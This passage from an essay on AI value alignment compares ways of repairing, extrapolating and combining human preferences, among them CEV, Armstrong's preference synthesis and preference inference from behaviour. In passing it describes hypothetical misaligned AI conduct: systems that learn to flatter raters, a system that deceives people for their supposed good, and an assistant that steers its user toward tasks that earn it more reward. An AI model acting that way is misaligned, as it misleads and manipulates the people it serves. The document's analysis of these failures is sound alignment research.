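We carry each old preference over to the new categories in proportion to these shares. For example, the preference for land over air supports mammals over insects by 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225, because half of land animals are mammals and 45% of air animals are insects. It also supports insects over mammals by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. We add up the contributions of all the old preferences in each direction, then subtract the smaller total from the larger.

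niplav gives the preference for land over water a strength of 1. By niplav's own definition of consistency it should be 1 + 2 = 3, so the table shows the results for both figures:

| New preference | If land beats water by 1 | If land beats water by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals over insects | 0.035 | −0.065 |
| Mammals over birds | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Insects over birds | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Mammals over fish | 0.63 | 1.53 |
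| Insects over fish | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| Birds over fish | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Whether these preferences need repair depends on the coherence standard. Neither column contains a cycle, so each already gives an ordering, with mammals first in the left column and insects first in the right. Getting a utility function would require repair, because the preference strengths aren't additive. In the left column, adding the preference for mammals over insects to the preference for insects over birds gives a preference for mammals over birds of 0.26, but the table lists 0.135.

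For the left column, least squares gives insects a score of 0.3625, mammals 0.2, birds 0.1125 and fish −0.675. This ranks insects above mammals, which reverses a preference that was not part of any cycle.

The strengths don't add up even from the consistent starting point, because they reflect how much of the old categories each new category covers as well as how good its members are. If land animals have a value of 3, air animals 2 and water animals 0, averaging these values by the shares gives 1.7/0.7 = 2.43 for mammals and 2.4/0.95 = 2.53 for insects. niplav's rule multiplies the difference between these averages by both total shares, 0.7 and 0.95, which gives the 0.065 in the table. The averages are already a utility function, so they need no repair.

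### Repairing twice or once

People's concepts can change more than once, and niplav shows that the result of least squares can then depend on when the repairs take place. Someone begins by preferring a to b by 1, and their concepts then change twice.

1. The person learns that a is 28% d, and that the rest of a was a confusion. They also learn that b is 57% c and 43% e. They now prefer d to c by 0.28 × 0.57 = 0.1596, and d to e by 0.28 × 0.43 = 0.1204. They have no preference between c and e.
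2. They then learn that d doesn't exist. Only 1.4% of c was real, and it was f. As for e, it was 34% f and 66% g.

If they repair their preferences only at the end, f and g tie, because both preferences they held after the first change involved d and disappear with it.

Now suppose they also repair their preferences after the first change. Since they prefer d to c by more than they prefer d to e, least squares adds a preference for e over c of 0.1596 − 0.1204 = 0.0392. This preference does not involve d, so the second change does not remove it. They end up preferring g to f by 0.0392 × 0.66 × 0.014, or about 0.00036.

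The difference is tiny only because the shares are small. If a had turned out to be entirely d, and b to be 90% c and 10% e, the early repair would put e above c by 0.8. If c and e then became f and g without loss, g would rank above f by 0.8, while a single repair at the end would still give a tie.

The timing of a repair can reverse a preference. Suppose the person with the left-hand column of animal preferences later discards birds and fish as confused concepts, and keeps mammals and insects. Without an earlier repair, they prefer mammals by 0.035. If they repaired their preferences first, they prefer insects by 0.1625. This can also happen when the original preferences are consistent. If the preference for land over water is set at 3 and all water animals count as fish, they prefer mammals by 0.175 without the early repair and insects by 0.0875 with it.

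Least squares gives exactly one set of scores each time, so these differences don't come from ties. A person's final values can still depend on when somebody applies the rule.

### What it would take to remove the dependence

A fixed timetable for repairing preferences does not guarantee a single result. If the rule is to repair them immediately after every change, the result depends on whether the discoveries arrive together. Someone who learned of both changes above on the same day would find that nothing real corresponded to a and would be indifferent between f and g, while someone who learned of them a week apart would prefer g.

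niplav conjectures that some other repair rule avoids the problem. One such rule declares the person indifferent between everything, but a useful rule should leave preferences alone if they are already consistent. That requirement leads to a contradiction in the same example. After the first change, the person prefers d to c by 0.1596 and d to e by 0.1204. Suppose that repairing now and repairing later always give the same result.

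- If the next change removes only c, the preference for d over e is all that remains. It is consistent, so a later repair leaves it at 0.1204, and a repair now must do the same.
- If the next change removes only e, the same reasoning fixes the preference for d over c at 0.1596. For the strengths to add up, a repair now must therefore put e above c by 0.0392.
- If the next change removes only d, no preference remains, and a later repair that treats the options alike leaves c and e tied. A repair now must then leave them tied too.

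The rule cannot both rank e above c and leave them tied, so any rule that ignores timing must either change some preferences that were already consistent or favour some options because of their names.

The dependence disappears if the person keeps the original preferences and a record of every conceptual change, and always starts again from there. When they need to decide something, they can repair a temporary copy and leave the original unchanged. But then nothing they work out along the way becomes permanent. If the woman who read Parfit spends twenty years caring about her memories and character, and then learns something new about the mind, she has to start again from the simple wish to survive that she had before reading the book. She might reasonably object that caring about her memories and character is now her own value.

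Another solution is to carry over scores instead of strengths of preference. De Blanc does this by describing each new state as a mixture of old ones and averaging their utilities. Averaging twice, through an intermediate model, gives the same result as averaging once with the combined map. The result is always a utility function, so nothing needs repair in between. In niplav's counterexample, c and e would both get the value of b because they consist only of b, so f and g would tie regardless of how the news arrived.

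This works only if the person's preferences come from consistent scores at the start and every new concept is entirely a mixture of old ones. It gives no value to something the old picture did not contain in any form. The maps also have to stay fixed. If the person searches for the best map after each of two discoveries, the two maps may not combine into the one they would have found by comparing the last model directly with the first.

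## Coherent extrapolated volition

Most of the cases so far concern one person's values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extrapolating the values of everyone alive and giving the result to a very powerful AI system as its goal. He wanted to keep the system from imposing its programmers' moral opinions on everyone else. The proposal, usually called CEV, had no technical design, and Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap it within a year. Writers on AI alignment were still arguing about it in 2026.

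### What the system would extrapolate

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since he would have asked for B if he had known.

The system would start from a model of each person's mind and predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. The last condition means the system would predict how people influence each other as well as what each would conclude alone.

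A person's wish to be different can overrule a present desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, when his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

The procedure counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore calls it an initial dynamic, a starting procedure for finding out which procedure people would choose next.

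Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to describe agreement between people, not consistency within one person's preferences. Many extrapolated volitions must strongly agree, be clear on the matter in question, and face no strong opposition. He doesn't want a simple majority vote, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. He expects some agreement because the wishes of groups that hate each other tend to cancel out, while people who wish everyone well want similar things wherever they live.

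### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust an extrapolation.

Spread measures how unpredictable the result is. A man might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Spread is the most like a tie of the five ways a single answer can fail to exist, because one procedure leads to several possible results. It can also include dependence on the order of changes, if chance decides what someone learns first. However, spread combines ignorance with indeterminacy. The causes Yudkowsky gives include quantum randomness, facts that nobody knows and calculations that would take too long. More information would remove only some of these, and we can't tell from a large spread whether it comes from ignorance or indeterminacy.

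Muddle measures self-contradiction, or how badly a person's wishes break a coherence standard. For example, someone who would reject a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas. The measure is somewhat like the cyclic part of the strengths in HodgeRank. The system only gives muddled wishes less weight, and the measure does not determine which standard to use or which wish he should give up.

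Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and whether the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

CEV lets people change a great deal but treats the result as less reliable the further they have gone, whereas niplav's formula uses distance to select the nearest replacement. CEV still faces the problem of rival measures, because how easy a change is to explain can conflict with how firm the steps behind it are. A proof with a thousand sound steps is firm but hard to explain, while a flattering guess may be easy to accept.

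None of the three quantities determines how to describe the starting point. Yudkowsky suggests a complete scan of each brain or an approximate model of each mind. But an infant's mind may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult, even though its parents want that for it. If the system extrapolated each person separately, it might develop the infant into something the parents would not recognise as human. This is one of his reasons for extrapolating people together.

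### What the system does about disagreement

Yudkowsky wants the system to leave people's options open where their predicted futures diverge, and to wait for them to decide. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense.

The system should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

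Two days after writing these rules, he decided that they might not belong in the initial dynamic. If every large change needs broad agreement, people may never replace a bad rule, including the agreement requirement itself. He therefore moved these rules to a list of features that people might want later.

Yudkowsky would still let the programmers try a few settings, such as different distances of extrapolation and two possible orders of evaluation, and accept one that gives a coherent result. He suggests allowing at least three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the system.

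Whether we combine people's values before or after extrapolating them can matter a lot. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* recommends finding humanity's shared volition first and extrapolating it afterwards, because people's ideals diverge more the further one extrapolates. For example, suppose three sisters inherit a house and want to give 40%, 45% and 80% of its price to charity. Suppose also that, after reflection, anyone above half wants to give everything and anyone below half wants to give nothing. Averaging first gives 55%, which extrapolates to giving everything. If we extrapolate first, two sisters want to give nothing and one wants to give everything.

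Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting procedures could lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. He says this would be fine as long as people ended up somewhere good, but judging that requires a standard of "good" that doesn't come from the end point itself. The Last Judge could supply one, though this would give one person's judgement a large role in a procedure meant to avoid that.

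### Armstrong's seven steps

Even a procedure that a person approves of might lead somewhere terrible. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, Armstrong imagines a possible extrapolation of himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other humans more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans, and extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures.
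4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience unclear, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything could be beautiful to the right observer, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is horrified that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

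Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen, not that it would. He also denies that Armstrong 7's values gain authority from having grown out of his own, since torture could make him accept any values. If he learned that his preferred way of improving himself led to Armstrong 7, he would choose a different way.

Values that change as little as possible at each step can still end up very different from the original ones. Suppose a man ranks five things by how much he cares about them: family, friends, strangers, animals, rocks. At each step he swaps two adjacent items, which reverses one of the ten pairs in the ranking and is the smallest change that gives a different ordering. After ten swaps his ranking can be rocks, animals, strangers, friends, family. This ordering is as far as possible from the first because every pair is reversed.

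In general, if no step moves him further than a distance e, then n steps can take him as far as n × e. To keep him near his starting point, we have to measure his distance from there. One reader who replied to Armstrong suggested allowing only two or three steps. That would work only with a rule for what counts as a single step, since otherwise the man could make all ten swaps at once and count them as one.

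### Whether the starting self should have a veto

Several replies to *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* point out mistakes in the steps. An unclear boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make everything equally alive, and deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular. A better-informed Armstrong might notice these mistakes and stop. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a different series could have better reasoning at each step and still end far from the original values. Another reader imagines showing the series to an AI system as something to avoid, but can't say which step is the first forbidden one or what general rule forbids it.

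The system could instead let Armstrong 1 judge the whole route before he takes it. One proposal is to simulate an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, and accept Armstrong 7's values only if he persuades Armstrong 1. But a far more intelligent Armstrong 7 might persuade him by manipulation. To exclude manipulation, the system needs to know which facts are morally relevant and which methods of persuasion are fair. A reader objects that a system with that knowledge would hardly need CEV.

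Giving the starting self a veto also protects his prejudices. As one reader notes, a deeply racist person would veto any change that ended in his not being racist, even if he would have accepted each of the reasons for it. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned abolition if they had seen where it led. Moral progress and Armstrong 7 can both be far from the starting values, so distance alone can't distinguish them. We would have to look at the reasons for each change and whether it corrected an error.

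Another reply is to use reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts both their ordinary desires and their ideals until the two are consistent. On the reader's account, CEV instead changes ordinary desires to fit the ideals. Reflective equilibrium allows more ways of reaching consistency, so its nearest result may be closer to the original values. For instance, a man who loves meat and wishes he didn't could drop either the love or the wish. But each option changes one desire, so this can produce another tie.

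Nobody could keep all the facts in mind at once, so the system also has to choose what the person learns and when. Hearing a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, and hearing a hundred stories of cruelty might make them care less, even if every story is true.

One reader proposes counting the end points that the procedure produces. If ten trillion sets of starting values lead to only a thousand end points, the procedure may determine the outcome more than the people do. Another reader replies that good procedures often have fewer end points than starting points. Both are right, because a small count could mean either that people are correcting the same mistakes or that the procedure is overriding their differences.

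### Acting only where the candidates agree

Suppose that extrapolation leaves a set of candidates and nothing makes one of them correct. A system could treat the set in several ways, which a simple example helps to compare. It manages a valley of 100 hectares, each of them either town or forest. The residents' extrapolated values give two candidates:

- The town candidate scores the valley by t, the number of hectares of town.
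- The balanced candidate scores it by √(t × (100 − t)), which is highest at 50 hectares of each and zero if either disappears.

A cautious system makes only the changes that are improvements under both candidates. If the valley has 30 hectares of town, expanding the town to 50 is an improvement under both. Expanding it further is an improvement only under the town candidate, not the balanced one, so the system stops at 50. Bernheim and Rangel similarly leave options unranked when a person's choices conflict.

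This rule is attractive because no change it allows is a loss by any candidate's standards, so a candidate that came from a faulty extrapolation can't do damage alone. It also fits Yudkowsky's modest hope that CEV would provide "emergency first aid" and leave people to plan their own future. Preventing a plague may be an improvement by every candidate's standards, even if the candidates differ on what an ideal society looks like.

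But the rule protects whatever already exists. A valley keeps 50 hectares of town if it starts with 50, and 90 if it starts with 90. Agreement between the candidates doesn't always give a single answer either. The balanced candidate scores 30 hectares of town at 45.8 and 65 hectares at 47.7, so if the system compares these directly, both candidates rank 65 higher. Starting from 30, the system would stop at 50 if it grew the town a little at a time, but could go straight to 65 in one move.

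Agreement also becomes rarer as the set grows. If each of twenty candidates had an independent 90% chance of approving a change, all twenty would approve it only 12% of the time. And if a flood will destroy a town unless the system diverts it into a forest, waiting for agreement favours a candidate that values the forest more.

### Averaging the candidates

A system that adds up the candidates' scores can always act. It also accounts for the strength of each candidate's preferences, so it can accept a small loss to one for a large gain to another, which a requirement of full agreement would block.

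The system needs to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. Each candidate's scale is arbitrary, but the total depends on it. If we add the two scores as written, the best valley has about 85 hectares of town. If we double the balanced candidate's score first, that falls to about 72 hectares, and if we multiply the score by five instead, it falls to about 60.

A natural solution is to rescale each candidate's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The town candidate's scores run from 0 to 100 and the balanced candidate's from 0 to 50, so this has the same effect as doubling the balanced candidate's scores, and the answer is 72 hectares. Suppose a law then forbids less than 50 hectares of town. Both candidates already prefer 50 to anything less, so the law removes only options that neither would choose. But the town candidate's scores now run from 50 to 100,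 and rescaling them again changes the answer to 85 hectares.

The candidates' utility numbers may not even mean the same thing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention a long dispute over whether utility measures something comparable between people or merely represents each person's own preferences. If it only represents preferences, there is no correct scale for comparing people. Yudkowsky's version of coherence has the same problem, because the system must compare the strength of different people's preferences to let a strong preference held by 10% of people outweigh a weak one held by 60%.

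Averaging may be more reasonable when the candidates are versions of one person, since she can sometimes say how much one concern matters to her compared with another. But the candidates exist partly because her answers to such questions were unclear.

### Letting people choose as they go

The residents could also decide for themselves, voting on each new piece of land after the system explained the options. Unlike the hypothetical choice in trusteeship, their votes would be real and could settle a question that had no answer before. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to leave important decisions open for the same reason, and expected people to gradually move to direct voting as they became wiser.

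He also thought that showing people CEV's reasoning would harm them, because they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves. But if the system hides its predictions, people decide without knowing facts that might change their minds, while revealing the predictions influences a decision the system was supposed to leave to them. Written arguments swayed people who reconsidered Allais's gambles, and a very capable system would probably be able to choose arguments that led people to a particular answer.

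Some choices also can't wait or can't be undone. If the residents clear an old forest this year, a different vote in ten years won't bring it back, and their children will have fewer options. The residents' votes could even form a cycle, like the preferences of the woman with three flats. People who haven't yet corrected their mistakes would make the decisions that idealisation was meant to improve.

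This response therefore works best for decisions that people can reverse. For irreversible decisions, the system could preserve the options, as long as doing so doesn't do too much harm. For example, keeping all the forest until everyone is sure might leave some residents without homes for decades.

### Giving up a coherent target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the demand for one coherent set of values. They argue that people often can't compare values as different as political freedom and material security, and that a system that ranked every combination of such values would replace that uncertainty with preferences nobody has. Such a system might push people towards a career or a form of society before they had decided what they wanted. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also argues against giving a general AI system a single utility function,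 because some objectives can't be reduced to one another.

The money pump doesn't prove that incomplete preferences are irrational. Suppose a woman can't compare a job in Paris with one in Rome, but prefers the Paris job with a bonus to the same job without it. She could start with the Paris job and bonus, switch to Rome, then switch to Paris without the bonus, and end up worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and Petersen that uses such rules to protect agents with incomplete preferences.

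That defence applies to gaps in a person's preferences, but not to cycles. The woman with three flats has compared every pair, so her preferences have no gaps. A system could avoid choosing which preference to reverse by not ranking the flats at all, but it would then discard all three preferences.

Instead of a general utility function, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest systems that are coherent only within each task, as tools are. A person may be willing to weigh cost against speed when planning a journey but not to weigh everything in life on one scale. But giving a general assistant a different goal for each task is not enough. Suppose it gets 10 points for correcting spelling and 4 for planning a budget, and tries to maximise its total. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for more spelling corrections.

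To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the assistant complete preferences among outcomes with the same sequence of tasks, and none between outcomes with different sequences. It would do each task well but have no preference about which task came next. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

Tasks with separate goals can still interfere with each other. In the valley, a housing tool might clear a hectare that a conservation tool had just planted. Someone would then have to decide which tool controls that hectare, so the conflict would become one over permissions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate standards for each system's role. This at least makes the decision public, but a negotiation can have several fair outcomes too.

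### Replacing extrapolation with minimum standards

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, share part of the motivation for CEV. People say they want accurate and honest AI systems, but they often reward agreement and flattery when they rate answers. A system trained on those ratings can learn to tell people what they want to hear. This supports looking to the values people would endorse on reflection rather than to their immediate reactions.

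Kazeev and Phan nevertheless reject CEV because it is "volitional all the way down". The right answer still depends on what people would want, so nobody can check it without solving the whole extrapolation problem. If the system concluded that idealised humans would approve of being deceived for their own good, it would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan would instead train systems to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for predictable law. They argue that achieving almost any set of goals requires these standards, and that CEV's conditions "knew more" and "thought faster" already assume accuracy and competence.

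They also object to negotiated standards. If the negotiators accept corruption or domestic violence, the agreement may endorse it. A fixed minimum would exclude such results whatever they wanted.

Researchers can test parts of the minimum now, for example by checking a system's forecasts against what happens. But the minimum only rules out some candidates and doesn't choose among the rest. Kazeev and Phan treat growth versus conservation as a legitimate disagreement, so both candidates for the valley would pass. Their measure of competence also depends on the user's goal, so if the user's goals are inconsistent, a competent system still needs some way to decide which to serve.

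### How much the choice matters

A system could avoid all these complications by picking one candidate and optimising for it. How much would be lost by the other candidates' standards depends on how powerful the system is and how the candidates differ.

Suppose the valley has 50 hectares of town and the system serves the town candidate. If it can convert only 10 hectares of forest, the balanced candidate's score falls from 50 to 49, a loss of 2%. If it can convert the whole valley, the forest disappears and the score falls to zero.

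A third candidate scores the valley by t^0.6 × (100 − t)^0.4, which gives weight to both town and forest but slightly more to town. A system that serves it will stop at 60 hectares of town however powerful it is, and the score on the balanced candidate is again only 2% below its maximum. So a difference in emphasis may lower that score only slightly, even though leaving out a value can reduce it to zero.

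Yudkowsky argues against writing a short list of moral principles into a powerful system because humans have hundreds of drives. A system that perfectly pursued only ten of them would sacrifice the others whenever they got in the way, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether the same worry applies between humans, since two people's values might also diverge under extreme optimisation.

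The similarity criterion may not reveal this. If a survey covers only valleys with at most 50 hectares of town, all three candidates rank every pair of valleys identically, because they all prefer more town throughout that range. If the residents rank them the same way, every candidate is at distance zero from their answers. The candidates disagree only about valleys unlike any in the survey, which are the ones a powerful system could create. A distance measure based on everyday choices therefore can't show whether picking the wrong candidate would be harmless or disastrous.

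Including everyone in the extrapolation doesn't remove the danger either. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people would turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility under CEV, but he refuses to rule out particular results in advance because he thinks that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The remaining safeguard is the Last Judge, who can stop the system but can't adjust what it does.

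The danger is smaller if the system looks for an acceptable result rather than the best one. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to work this way. In the valley, a system that had to give each of the three candidates at least half of its highest possible score could choose any town from 50 to 93 hectares. It would not have to decide which candidate was correct, and none would lose everything. Somebody would still have to set the threshold and choose the candidates, and the threshold would not protect a value that every candidate leaves out.

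## Armstrong's synthesis of one person's preferences

Armstrong, who worried that extrapolation might lead him to value rocks above life, proposes instead to combine the preferences one person has at about one moment, contradictions included, into a utility function for an AI system to pursue. He sketched this proposal in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and developed it in a 2019 research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI system, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining the preferences. The method removes preferences that rest on factual errors, but it doesn't otherwise idealize the person, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function.

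### From mental models to a utility function

The method has five steps.

1. The system looks for partial preferences. A person has one when she imagines two situations that differ in a single respect and regards one as better, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". The system finds them through short hypothetical questions, because a long discussion could create preferences she didn't have.
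2. It gives each partial preference a weight for its strength. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered. Armstrong expects machine learning to do this.
4. It uses her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, to raise or lower the weights. An example is "I want to be more generous".
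5. It adds everything up, so that an outcome scores highly if it satisfies preferences with large weights.

People may also have preferences about the method. A philosopher might want meta-preferences to count for more, and the system can adjust its rules accordingly.

### Bacon and slimness

Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Always eating bacon scores 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and never eating it scores 0 for bacon and 1 for slimness. In his first version of the method, weights run from 0 to 100, and each value can endorse or oppose another by an amount between 1 and −1.

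Suppose a man gives bacon a weight of 60 and slimness a weight of 40. Always eating bacon then scores 60 and never eating it scores 40, so the system serves bacon. But he also thinks that short-term pleasures should count for less. This meta-preference has a weight of 60 and opposes his liking for bacon by −0.5, so it takes 0.5 × 60 = 30 off the weight of bacon. Never eating bacon now scores higher, by 40 to 30.

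That calculation applies the meta-preference first. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that the agenda works in this order, starting with the highest level of preferences and moving down. The earlier version had to allow for values that refer to each other in a circle, which have no highest level. In that version, Armstrong therefore puts the values in every possible order, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the resulting weights. The man's three values have six orders, and the meta-preference comes before bacon in three of them. Bacon's average weight is therefore (30 + 60)/2 = 45, and the system serves bacon again.

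*Learning (meta-)preferences* describes a third rule, under which higher-order preferences override all lower ones. If the man holds even a weak view that his liking for bacon is a bias, the rule gives that liking no weight.

| Rule | Weight of bacon | Weight of slimness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the meta-preference | 60 | 40 | Always bacon |
| Apply the meta-preference first | 30 | 40 | Never bacon |
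| Average over all orders | 45 | 40 | Always bacon |
| Let the meta-preference override | 0 | 40 | Never bacon |

The result also depends on the weight of the meta-preference. The man no longer gets bacon once that weight exceeds 40 if the system applies the meta-preference first, or 80 if it averages. For any weight between 40 and 80, Armstrong's two versions give opposite answers.

The rules disagree less if there is a good compromise. Suppose eating bacon only at weekends scores 0.7 for both bacon and slimness. The first three rules in the table all choose it, with scores of 70, 49 and 59.5, and only the overriding rule still forbids bacon altogether. Armstrong thinks preferences are rarely completely opposed, so a weighted sum will usually find a compromise like this.

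### The distance measure inside the method

Adding weights doesn't deal with preferences whose strengths contradict each other. *Full toy model for preference learning* shows how Armstrong handles these. He imagines a robot whose sloppy training left it with several overlapping preferences about sorting red cubes and blue eggs. It prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong bin by 20, the right bin to the floor by 12, and the floor to the wrong bin by 12. The last two strengths add up to 24, not 20, so no set of scores fits all three.

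Armstrong gives the right bin a score of 10.46, the floor 0 and the wrong bin −10.46. Ordinary least squares, as in HodgeRank, would give the right bin 10.67. We get Armstrong's 10.46 if we multiply each squared error by the strength of the preference, which makes strong preferences harder to change.

So the method already contains a similarity criterion, and the choice of distance measure can change the ranking. A reader of *Toy model piece 1* asked how an earlier version of the method would handle a cycle of three options. If the woman looking for a flat prefers a to b by 5, b to c by 2 and c to a by 1, HodgeRank and the formula that matches Armstrong's figures both rank the flats a-c-b. But if her preference for a over b is 3.5, HodgeRank still puts c above b, by 0.17, while the other formula puts b above c, by 0.18.

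The order of the steps matters for the robot too. It has two weak preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1, and a meta-preference of weight 2 that only the bins should matter. Armstrong applies the meta-preference to the weights of the two conveyor-belt preferences before combining them, so both disappear. If he had combined them first, they would have produced rewards as low as −4.44, which a meta-preference of weight 2 could not cancel.

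### Adequate, not uniquely correct

Armstrong describes the utility function as something we construct, and he expects many ways of constructing it to be acceptable. He does not claim that one of these rules is the correct one. When a reader asked about the reasons for his choices, he replied that "not all the options I chose have deep philosophical justifications".

In his view, the search for an elegant answer has done harm. A theory on which only pleasure matters is complete, but it ignores most of what people value. He proposes aiming for an adequate answer, which must meet two conditions:

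- It does not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values.
- If the person holds a value or meta-value strongly, it has a strong influence on the result, unless their other values point strongly the other way.

Armstrong takes a similar approach to questions the person has never considered. Suppose the man could eat bacon and stay slim by having liposuction. He will oppose this if he first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if he first hears it described as a way for efficient people to optimise. The system averages the weights he would give his opposition across futures in which he forms a view without manipulation. If the weight would be 30 in half of those futures and 0 in the rest, the system uses 15.

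This average can be computed even if there is no fact about what the man really thinks of liposuction, but it requires a rule for which futures count as free of manipulation. Armstrong calls this a critical problem that he has yet to solve. The man will also live in only one of the futures, so the system will act on a weight of 15 when his own weight is either 30 or 0. Armstrong points out that people may object to this, and that some will reject any utility function computed for them simply because a machine computed it.

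### Where adequacy ends

The second condition for adequacy is a similarity criterion with a threshold. It excludes replacements that lose too much of what the person cares about, but it doesn't require the nearest one. This avoids some of the earlier problems. If two replacements are both adequate, a tie between them isn't a problem, and a tiny difference in distance no longer rules one out. The utility function based only on riding a dolphin would fail this condition under any sensible measure of similarity.

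Near the threshold, however, the choice of measure matters as much as before. The overriding rule reduces the weight of bacon from 60 to zero. A critic could say that this discards one of the man's strongest values, and a defender could reply that slimness and the meta-preference count strongly against it. Armstrong's condition doesn't define how strong that opposition must be, or how much influence is enough.

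The first condition, which concerns outcomes, seems more promising. Armstrong argues that an approximate utility function could be far from the ideal one by some formal measure, yet still lead to a world that the ideal one ranks highly. In the valley example, two candidates with different ideal balances of town and forest could each lead to a valley that the other ranks highly. Testing candidates by their results would therefore allow for many harmless differences between them.

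But the person's current values may conflict over what counts as a disaster. Suppose that by one of the man's values liposuction defiles the human body, while by the rest it is a minor operation. If one value is enough to make an outcome count as a disaster, very little will pass the test, and if the system decides by adding up the values, it is checking the synthesis against itself. Armstrong considers a Last Judge a sensible precaution and answers that people can keep a few standards outside the calculation, but somebody then has to choose those standards.

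This may not matter much for extreme outcomes. Nearly everything a person cares about is a reason not to kill everyone, or not to end all human contact because it is sometimes painful. Adequacy is useful for ruling out such outcomes, but it is a much vaguer standard for everyday questions such as how often a man should eat bacon.

### Two explanations of one man's breakfast

The method starts by finding preferences in a person's mental models, although inferring them from behaviour would be easier. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer preferences from behaviour by finding a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, that would explain what someone does. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot infer a person's reward function from behaviour without assumptions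 about how the person chooses.

Suppose the man eats bacon when he is alone and refuses it when his friends are watching. Here are two explanations:

- He wants to be slim. He acts on this when his friends are watching and gives in to temptation when he is alone.
- He wants bacon. He acts on this when he is alone and gives in to social pressure when his friends are watching.

Both explanations predict every breakfast correctly, but a friend should clear the bacon out of the man's fridge if she believes he wants to be slim, and should leave it there and ask the others to stop staring at him if she believes he wants bacon.

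Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour π if p(R) = π. In the first explanation of why someone refuses bacon in company but eats it alone, R gives 1 for refusing bacon and −1 for eating it, and p picks the better action in company and the worse one alone. The second explanation reverses both parts, with −R as the reward function and a planner that picks the worse action in company and the better one alone. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. We can do this with any planner and reward function, so we can never tell a set of preferences from its exact opposite by behaviour alone.

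Every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. The man might want only to ride dolphins and be very bad at arranging it. Watching him for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. They also cite a theorem implying that, whatever the observer does to help, there is some reward function by which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

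### Why simplicity does not decide

Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data. They often prefer simpler theories, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour contain enough information to work out that behaviour. So they cannot be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
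2. Given such a description, a few extra lines of code produce some absurd explanations. He wants to do exactly what he does, and chooses perfectly. He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always chooses the worst action. He wants nothing, and acts from fixed habits.
3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
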